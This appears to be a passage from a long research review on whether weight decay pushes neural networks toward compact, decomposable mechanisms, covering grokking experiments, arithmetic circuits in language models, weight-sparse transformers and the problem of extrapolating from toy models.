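Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, using AdamW and the GPT-3 recipe. They measured pseudo-rank, the smallest share of a matrix's singular values that adds up to 95% of their total. Stronger weight decay on the attention layers lowered the pseudo-rank of both the query-key and value-output matrix products, and a decay strength of λ = 0.1 was enough to make it noticeably lower than with no decay.

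They also varied decay separately in the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. These are some of the resulting perplexities, where lower is better:

| | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward λ = 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| Feed-forward λ = 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| Feed-forward λ = 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

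In all three rows, raising attention decay to 0.1 helped, and raising it further to 0.25 hurt. Some of these differences are close to the standard errors (0.01 to 0.03), but the pattern is consistent. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a little rank reduction is useful and too much is harmful. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that cutting the rank of attention matrices after training mostly harmed reasoning, while cutting the rank of feed-forward matrices improved it.

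If losing rank does harm prediction, then weight decay removed directions the model was using as well as directions it didn't need, unlike in modular addition. However, changing λ also changes the effective learning rate of the attention weights, which alone could explain the higher perplexity. Kobayashi and colleagues did not run a comparison that held the effective learning rate fixed.

Most of the benefit of weight decay came from the feed-forward layers, where raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity by about 0.4. A nonlinear step separates the two matrices in those layers, so the theorem about matrix products does not apply to them. Lower attention rank therefore cannot be the main reason weight decay improved this model.

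### The evidence from Llama 2

Kobayashi and colleagues examined the released weights of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained with λ = 0.1, to see whether the same pressure acts in larger models. In most heads, matching rows of the query and key matrices had similar norms, as expected if the matrices are balanced. In nearly all heads, the sum of the singular values of the matrices' product was almost equal to ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

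These measurements fit the theory but do not show that decay reduced the rank. They show only that the two penalties are nearly equal at Llama 2's final weights, which can be true at any rank. The weights may also have been nearly balanced from the start. Each query or key matrix in this model has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. If two such matrices start with random entries of the same typical size, the squared norms of matching rows differ by only a few per cent, and the two sides of the inequality differ by about 1%. Under gradient flow without decay, AᵀA − BᵀB never changes, so matrices that start balanced stay balanced. AdamW does not preserve balance exactly, but without a Llama 2 trained at λ = 0, one can't tell how much of the final balance came from decay.

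### Stronger decay in models of up to 4 billion parameters

Han and colleagues provide better evidence on modern models, because they trained copies that differed only in weight decay. They used the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures. They trained most models on 20 tokens per parameter and one group on 140. They then fine-tuned each copy on six sets of reasoning problems, five sets of language and common-sense questions, and one set of safety instructions.

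The table lists the best λ for validation loss after pretraining and for reasoning accuracy after fine-tuning. The figures in brackets are the total decay (peak learning rate × λ × number of steps), calculated from their settings.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 (1.2) | 1.0 (2.4) |
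| Llama-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 (1.9) | 1.0 (3.8) |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 (5.7) | 1.0 (5.7) |
| OLMo-2 design, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 (3.4) | 1.0 (5.7) |
| OLMo-2 design, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 (4.0) | 0.3 (12) |

The entries for the largest model and the longest runs are rough, because Han and colleagues could test only three values of λ for the largest model and four for the longest runs. Still, the best λ for fine-tuning was never lower than the best λ for pretraining loss, and always above the usual 0.1. At 140 tokens per parameter, the pretraining loss was 2.6088 with λ = 0.1, 2.6208 with λ = 0.3 and 2.7064 with λ = 1.0, but the two models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

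The advantage of stronger decay also held across different pretraining learning rates, and across different learning rates, batch sizes and decay values in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, however, the model trained on 140 tokens per parameter with λ = 1.0 scored 56% on the common-sense benchmarks, compared with 61% for λ = 0.1. In some cases, models that learned more from fine-tuning also lost more of what they had learned in pretraining.

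Han and colleagues then looked for changes inside the models that might explain the benefit. They found three:

- **Lower rank in attention.** In the OLMo-2 models, λ = 1.0 roughly halved the pseudo-rank of the query-key product. The value-projection product stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 designs it hardly changed until λ exceeded 1.0, where it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.
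- **More accessible information.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles tended to be more accurate at every layer in models with stronger decay.
- **Less overfitting.** Stronger decay narrowed the gap between the finished model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap in one-pass training. Han and colleagues measured the training loss by returning to text the model had already seen, which can reveal traces of memorisation that an ordinary training curve would miss.

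The experiments show that stronger weight decay causes these changes, but not that the changes improve fine-tuning. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, since they could not change attention rank without changing other things in the model. They also did not match effective learning rates, so larger relative updates during training may have partly caused the lower rank.

The better probes are also not evidence that the weights are compact, since a model could encode sentiment along one clear direction and still have weights that are hard to compress. Better probes might make interpretability easier, because many methods look for information in single directions, but an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

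### Why the usual setting had different effects

With λ = 0.1, attention products stayed close to full rank in the OLMo-2 models of Han and colleagues, but their rank fell noticeably in the smaller model of Kobayashi and colleagues. At first, total decay seems to explain the difference. It was about 10 in the smaller model, which was trained for over 100,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.001, and only about 0.6 in the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

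But the finished OLMo-2-1B also has nearly full rank, even though its developers trained it about 144 times as long, which should have given weight decay more time to act. Han and colleagues conclude that training time does not reduce the rank of the attention matrices. Their models trained on 140 tokens per parameter did have a somewhat lower rank at λ = 0.1, but the researchers suspect this was because the learning-rate schedule kept the rate high for most of training instead of lowering it gradually.

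Batch size and learning rate may therefore matter more than the length of training. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* reports that weight decay favours low rank more strongly when batches are smaller or learning rates are higher. Kobayashi and colleagues used about 97,000 tokens per batch, while the OLMo-2 runs used 2.1 million and a peak learning rate less than half as high. The comparison is only suggestive, because the result is for SGD and the language models were trained with AdamW. If it carries over, the large batches of frontier pretraining would weaken this pressure toward low rank. Wider use of Muon, which makes equally strong updates in every direction, would probably weaken it further.

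### Rising and falling complexity in toy networks

DeMoss and colleagues measured the description length of toy networks throughout training to see whether the networks first became complicated and later simplified, which a lower final rank does not show. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20–30% of each operation's table as training data.

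DeMoss and colleagues found that compressing the raw weights was almost useless, because most of their digits hold noise from random initialization and training. They therefore rounded the weights and removed weak singular directions, as long as the training loss changed by less than a set amount. They searched for the combination of rounding and rank that gave the smallest file after ordinary compression. That file was 30–40 times smaller than they could achieve by compressing the raw weights.

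With this method, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Effective rank also fell. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks did not generalise. Rounding alone failed to detect the fall in complexity in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction, so a flat curve from a crude compressor is weak evidence that a network has not become simpler.

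The unregularised runs also don't prove that the fall in complexity requires weight decay. Prieto and colleagues showed that rounding errors can stop such networks from learning, so the networks may have stayed complex because training stalled. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, found low-rank solutions without decay. When they trained a network on 30% of the modular-addition table, low rank appeared only with decay and at the same time as generalisation. When they used 90% of the table and no decay, the network generalised, and the extra data gave it a low rank from early in training, without a late cleanup. Its norm was not small, as many of its singular values were above 1.

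Simplification may also follow generalisation instead of causing it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) examined networks that learned to check nested brackets or translate short commands into actions. In one bracket network, the two largest singular values of the query matrix fell from 1.39 and 1.36 to 1.24 and less than 0.001 by step 20,000, leaving the matrix with an effective rank of 1. This did not happen in networks trained without weight decay. But the gap between the two values was still small when the networks grokked, and it kept growing long afterwards.

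*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) studies a penalty that directly targets rank. It likewise cautions that its experiments do not establish that falling rank causes generalisation, even where rank falls before the network generalises. In these tasks, weight decay can clearly make weights more compact, but a network does not always need compact weights to generalise.

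### Whether language models show a late fall

Yunis and colleagues also tracked larger networks, including a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The transformer's effective rank generally declined throughout training, and declined further with stronger weight decay. In these larger networks, they saw a less obvious drop than in grokking and no sudden change from memorising to generalising. They also observed that a few singular values grew faster than the rest, which would be expected to lower effective rank gradually from a random start. The decline therefore doesn't show that the network removed an earlier, more complicated solution.

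They then deleted the weaker half of the singular values in every matrix except those in the final layer. The networks performed almost as well as before, so the weaker directions contributed little. This is a modest form of compactness, because storing an n × n matrix as k separate directions takes about 2nk numbers, and keeping half of the directions therefore saves no space.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which includes an updated version of this work, suggests that low-rank solutions may be impossible in language modelling because a model has to memorise the behaviour of rare words. Classifying images into ten categories doesn't require comparable memorisation.

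Language models' weights can shrink late in training, but this is probably a result of the learning-rate schedule and not a sign of cleanup. In Apte's runs with standard decay, the typical size of the weights fell by about 60% from its peak. The learning rate in those runs fell to a tenth of its peak. By Kosson and colleagues' formula, the norm of scale-invariant weights is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so it should settle about 68% lower after such a fall, whatever the model has learned. The formula is for AdamW and Apte used Muon, but Muon's updates also have a nearly fixed size.

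The expert pathways in OLMoE became slightly more alike late in training, which makes them a more interesting candidate for simplicity pressure, but Li and colleagues could not vary the weight decay in that model.

A late fall may also be the wrong thing to expect. DeMoss and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length, by which the best model minimises

bits needed to describe the model + bits needed to encode the data with its help.

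In modular addition, one rule covers every new example, so the best model stops growing once it has the rule. In language, the best model becomes more complex as the corpus grows, because more facts come up often enough to be worth storing. For example, if storing a fact takes 100 bits and saves 4 bits each time the fact comes up, storing it saves bits overall once it has come up more than 25 times. So a language model's complexity could rise throughout pretraining even if training perfectly favored short descriptions.

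The lack of a visible fall therefore does not rule out simplicity pressure. A better test would use the method of DeMoss and colleagues to compress models trained with and without weight decay at the same effective learning rate. If weight decay favours compact solutions, the model trained with it should need fewer bits at the same loss, and compressing saved checkpoints would show when the difference arose.

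## Whether language models hold clean algorithms for arithmetic

A lower rank or a shorter description shows that a network is more compact, but Condition 5 also requires it to be decomposable. Arithmetic is a natural place to check this, because the cleanest circuit in the toy experiments was for modular addition. Researchers have found recognisable parts in the arithmetic of pretrained language models, but these are more numerous and less exact than those of the toy network. Researchers disagree about whether these parts amount to an algorithm.

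### Rough size and exact last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.7% of new sums right. They also read off the answer the model would have given at each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

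To explain this, they split each layer's contribution into waves along the number line. A slow wave favours all numbers of about the right size. A wave with a period of 2 favours either the even or the odd numbers, and waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 together settle the last digit. Removing slow or fast waves from the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both had these effects on accuracy:

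| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward layers therefore do most of the computation of the answer's approximate size, and the attention layers do more to determine its last digit. The model's errors fit this division. Removing the slow waves from the feed-forward layers typically made the answer wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers made it wrong by less than 6.

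Fine-tuning on sums could have created this mechanism, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Phi-2, which had not been fine-tuned on sums, giving them only four worked examples in the prompt. They found similar waves. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10, as expected if the last digit is right and the rough size is wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

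Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a complete algorithm for addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. In their account, a model represents a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, using nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

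Activation patching can test whether a model uses the helix fitted to its number activations. The method copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. In GPT-J, copying the whole activation for a number raised the score of the matching answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add by rotation, as the modular-addition network does. In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of all 448, and 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75%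 of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, but they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric formulas as the toy network. Their account is weakest for the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the a + b helix had less influence than in the other two models. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods that a model uses at once.

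### Thousands of neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and came to a different conclusion. In Llama 3 8B, they found a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right. About 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers accounted for most of that performance.

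They then plotted when each of these neurons responds. One neuron is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different conditions, such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to simple rules like these, and call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

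Several vague rules can together pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron might promote answers from 150 to 180, another answers from 140 to 165, and a third answers ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three.

Switching off every neuron that follows a given rule lowered accuracy on problems the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems, so the neurons matter more for the problems their rules cover. But they follow the rules imperfectly. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between its responses and the rule passed a threshold of 0.6, and some neurons don't activate on problems their rules cover.

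The mechanism is decomposable in the sense that people can read and test many of its neurons, but no short description covers all of it. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that operation, and each answer depends on the sum of many small contributions. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from missing rules. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

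Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier mechanism that the rules might have replaced, which is the closest anyone has come to testing for a grokking-like change in a language model's arithmetic. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually, and at each checkpoint the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all the rules. Switching off the matching rules ruined the model's arithmetic at every checkpoint, so the model was not relying on a stored table of sums. However, they started at step 23,000 because the model could not do arithmetic well before then, so they could have missed a memorising phase that ended earlier.

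The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to a range of answers may follow the peak of a wave with a much longer period. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons together apply one rule to every pair of numbers or each handle only some of the cases. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

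### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers have traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They used a substitute network made of "features", units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, and worked out which features drive which others. Two pathways run in parallel:

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for sums near 92.
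- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds one for sums that end in 5.

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. In this account, the model does not carry a 1 from the units to the tens, so the rough pathway has to be accurate enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is off by 10, and most of GPT-J's errors were also multiples of 10. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

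The modular-addition network computes the same sum by adding positions on five circles. On the first, 36 is at 52/113 of a full turn and 59 is at 35/113, which add to 87/113, the position of 95. The procedure is the same for every pair of numbers. Claude's features, by contrast, each cover a range of numbers or a particular pair of last digits. Its last-digit pathway is a memorised table with at most 100 entries, yet it works for numbers of any size. The toy account treats memorising and general solutions as competing alternatives, but in Claude a small memorised table is part of a general method.

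Claude also reuses its addition table in other contexts. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in astronomical tables and in lists of journal citations. In the citations, adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9 gives a publication year ending in 5. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 in one citation changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that people can isolate and test at least some parts of a commercial model.

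The evidence depends on the substitute network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) warn that methods that use such a network hide computations that researchers only partly understand, so the resulting circuits may partly reflect the chosen method. They also note that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

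*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The toy result might instead suggest a separate circle for each cyclic task, such as a circle of 12 for months. Reusing one procedure could make a model more compact, but that procedure would differ from the one the toy network learned.

### An approximate carry in longer sums

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an approximate quantity also seems to determine carries in longer sums. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into each digit before it writes the columns further right.

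Wen and colleagues express this carry as the whole-number part of

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, the carry is 1, and the first digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

They propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of Φ. Mistakes should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number. For example, if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, a true value of 1.51 would almost never lead to the wrong carry, but the estimate for a true value of 1.02 would fall below 1 about a third of the time. The model's errors clustered where Φ was near a whole number, and many of its wrong digits were off by one.

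This helps to interpret the models' mistakes more generally. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which could mean that it has no algorithm for addition or that noise disrupts an orderly one. Wen and colleagues focus on the last layer, so their results are better evidence of what the model represents just before it answers than of how it computes the answer.

### Why periodic features do not reveal a cleanup

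The waves in language models resemble those in the modular-addition network, but *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this resemblance is not enough to infer that a similar process produced them. The paper examines the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, where an embedding is the vector with which a model first represents a token. Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every pretrained language model tested, in older word embeddings, and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no neural network. People probably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to produce such a pattern.

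A peak does not even guarantee that the last digit is easy to read from the embedding. Suppose a model represents each number by A × (last digit) + B × (the remaining digits). With A = 1 and B = 0.001, all numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1 instead, 9, 18 and 27 all get the value 9, so the last digit cannot be recovered. The peaks at a period of 10 and its fractions are equally high in both cases because they depend only on A.

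Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read the last digit from embeddings. They trained both the networks, which had about 300 million parameters, and word2vec, an older word-embedding method, on 10 billion tokens of web text. All the representations below had the peaks.

| Source of the number representation | Probe score for the last digit (0 = chance, 100 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained with Muon | 85.4 |
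| Transformer trained with AdamW | 72.1 |
| Transformer (Muon), at most one number per passage | 45.0 |
| word2vec | 29.3 |
| Transformer (Muon), numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Transformer (Muon), numbers redrawn at random by frequency | about 0 |
| LSTM, an older type of network | about 0 |
| Raw frequency of each number | about 0 |

The usable structure thus depends on which words and other numbers appear near a number. It also depends on the architecture, since the LSTM learned it only after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Muon's advantage over AdamW in the transformer is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by the small experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues, that Muon generally makes shared structure harder to learn.

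During pretraining, the peaks and the probe scores rose together smoothly. A smooth rise doesn't rule out simplicity pressure, but it gives no sign that training removed an earlier solution.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models had to produce the answer in blocks of three digits, so each block was a sum modulo 1,000. Both optimisers produced the same clear periodic structure. With numbers of up to three digits, there were only about 500,000 different sums, and the models saw each about 1,000 times. This repetition is much closer to the toy conditions. One of the two AdamW runs grokked and the other never generalised, but the periodic structure varied between runs and the probes stayed near chance. The clear structure came from how the task divided the numbers into tokens, not from repeating examples.

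A model can also learn this structure from text before it learns to add. Zhou and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on sums, and it reached 54% accuracy on new ones. When they gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100% in all five runs. A language model that already has such embeddings may find a general method for addition without first memorising many sums. These studies did not isolate the effect of weight decay, so it may still contribute, but the waves are not evidence that it does.

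### Circuits that training forces to be small

Gao and colleagues more directly forced transformers to use few connections. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code with AdamW, and after each step set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Zeroing weights this way is a much stronger constraint than weight decay, which leaves almost all weights in use.

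The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right choice, while everything else was held at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

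The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and removing the circuit severely damaged performance.

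Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of another circuit to predict a failure. This circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They expected a very long list to dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused it in dense models of similar ability.

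Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and making a model of fixed size sparser worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits to analyse by hand partly because the circuits looked simple, and on harder tasks the models still spread concepts over several nodes. None of the tasks was arithmetic, so this work does not show whether a sparse model would add by rotation, by rules or in some other way.

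*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from circuits to single weights. It examines a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. People could individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models, but not in the dense models.

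### Too little pressure or inadequate tools

The sparse models suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to be decomposable. Two models with the same loss can need circuits that differ in size by a factor of 16, so low loss alone does not select the more readable model. If standard training already favoured small, separate circuits, forcing weights to zero should have shrunk the circuits much less.

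The difference could also come from superposition, in which features share neurons, rather than from weak simplicity pressure. Superposition may be how a dense model reaches the same loss with far less computation. Training could then favour a simple set of computations but store them in an overlapping form. The result for interpretability would be similar, since researchers would still have to separate the computations.

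The main reply is that dense models may contain clean mechanisms that current tools miss. Gao and colleagues measured circuits by counting the connections between individual neurons and channels. The modular-addition network might score badly on this measure because most of its 512 neurons take part in the computation. It looks simple only when described in terms of waves. A language model could be equally simple under a description that nobody has found yet. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* allows for this possibility, since it treats finding an interpretable way to describe dense models' weights as an unsolved problem.

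Gao and colleagues offer some preliminary support for this reply. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently holds information that corresponds to the sparse model's readable signal. But they had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and a successful edit doesn't establish that both models reach their answers by the same steps.

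The arithmetic findings fall between the two positions. Claude's last-digit table and the predictable carry errors in Qwen3-4B count against the view that dense models are hopelessly tangled. But no study has recovered a complete and exact procedure from an ordinary language model, even for two-digit addition. Better tools might find one, which is a good reason to keep looking but not evidence that condition 5 holds.

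Researchers could make failed searches more informative by testing their tools on dense networks that contain a disguised known algorithm. For example, they could take a network that adds by a known method, rotate its internal activations, adjust its weights so that its answers stay the same, and hide it among unrelated computations. If the tools reliably recovered the algorithm there, their failure to find one in a language model would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks one.

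## What would justify extrapolating from toy models

The belief that pretraining produces clean mechanisms still depends largely on toy networks. Three kinds of evidence could justify extending the toy results to large models:

- **Shared conditions.** The five conditions of the toy argument also hold in pretraining.
- **A continuous series of experiments.** Researchers turn a toy set-up into pretraining one feature at a time, and the effect survives every change.
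- **A graded effect at every scale.** Raising weight decay by a given factor simplifies circuits by a similar amount in small and large models.

The conditions that pretraining shares with toy models currently give little support for extrapolating from them. Many pretraining runs contain enough total weight decay, but a language model has no fixed training set to memorise first, and its loss gradient never vanishes. A graded effect, where large models get simpler as weight decay increases, would be more convincing, because it could show that decay simplifies them even if the toy explanation of how it does so is wrong. Han and colleagues found such an effect on the rank of some attention matrices, but they did not measure circuits.

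### Rats, mice and the extrapolator's circle

Biologists face the same problem when they experiment on animals. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, cause cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them get liver cancer more often, but many of these people also have hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. An experiment on humans would be unethical, so researchers had to decide whether humans are more like rats or mice.

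This seems to require knowing what aflatoxins do in humans, in which case the animals are unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the whole causal chain in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where a difference is likely to matter. Late stages are the most useful to compare, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome must affect them too.

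Mice, rats and humans metabolize aflatoxins similarly at first, but only mice then detoxify the product very effectively. In rats, the product also binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers found in human cells in the laboratory too. They could therefore conclude that the rat is a better model of humans than the mouse without tracing the whole process in people.

In the toy account of grokking, weight decay starts a causal chain that ends in a small circuit that is easy to separate from the rest of the network. By Steel's reasoning, researchers should compare the finished circuits of toy and language models. The amount of weight decay and the parameter norm are easier to compare, but they come at the start of the chain.

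Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three ways two systems can differ. A variable can have different values, its effect can be stronger or weaker, or the causal path can be missing. Total decay often has similar values in toy runs and in pretraining, but normalisation layers may weaken its effect. The path may also be missing if one-pass training leaves no memorised answers to remove.

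Khosrowi doubts that comparative process tracing can predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried in the target, at least from the kind of statistical data economists prefer. Language models are easier to study than people in this respect, since researchers can train the same model with and without weight decay. They can run this experiment directly on a model with a billion parameters instead of extrapolating from a toy model. For the largest models, the cost of the experiment makes the extrapolator's circle a real obstacle, because justifying the extrapolation requires already knowing what it was meant to show about the target.

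Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that the usual question of whether a result holds outside the experiment encourages poor reasoning about evidence. A researcher who shares this worry would start from what is known about language models and use toy networks mainly as a source of hypotheses.

### Grammar rules learned late

Several experiments have used tasks that are closer to language than modular arithmetic is. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained networks on grammar. In one task, the network turned statements into questions, such as "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives the right answer here. The training examples fitted both rules, but the test used sentences for which only the main-clause rule works, such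 as "The dog that can bark has eaten".

Earlier studies had reported accuracies below 20% on such tests, but they had stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off. When Murty and colleagues kept training, for 300,000 steps on 100,000 examples, average accuracy reached 80%, and some networks were almost perfect.

The experiment replaced arithmetic symbols with English sentences. It also changed what the network had to unlearn, from a list of memorised answers to a simple wrong rule. Before the delay began, the network could already handle new sentences of the kinds it had trained on. The experiment kept other toy features, including a small model, an artificial grammar and repeated examples.

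Because the training loss did not favour either rule, something else in training must have led the networks to the main-clause rule. This is good evidence that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it favours those with a low norm. The weight norm grew in every network and did not predict which ones generalised. The best predictor was how closely a network's computation could be approximated by a tree-structured one, which combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences. This offers some support for condition 5, since the parts of a tree-structured computation are easier to study separately. But the networks became more tree-like even when they never learned to generalise.

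This result is hard to extend to pretraining for two reasons. Networks of medium depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed, so the effect does not simply grow with size. Ordinary text also contains sentences that reveal the correct rule, so a language model can learn it directly from the training loss.

### Combining facts that the network has stored

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the kind of knowledge that language models need by training an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on invented facts. "Atomic" facts state one relation, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". An "inferred" fact combines two of them, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The training data included all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, and the model had to work out the remaining inferred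 facts.

The main run had 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact. The network fitted its training facts after about 14,000 steps, and by then its best accuracy on new combinations was 9.2%. That accuracy became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. More inferred facts per atomic fact shortened the delay, and at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio had little effect on the delay relative to the time needed to fit the data.

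Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the data matters, not their size. They explain this by counting what each solution must store. A memorising network stores every atomic and inferred fact. A general network stores the atomic facts, plus at most one more copy of them for the second step of the inference. With A atomic facts and φ inferred facts for each, the totals are A(1 + φ) and at most 2A. With their settings, the numbers are:

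| Entities | Ratio φ | Facts stored by memorising | Most facts the general solution stores | Memorising ÷ general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 312,000 | 76,000 | 4.1 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 623,000 | 152,000 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 |

This refines the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues but is consistent with their efficiency account. In modular addition, new examples make memorising less efficient but don't change the efficiency of the rule. Here, new entities make both solutions less efficient. It follows that, for language models, the size of the corpus matters much less than how many consequences of each fact the text spells out.

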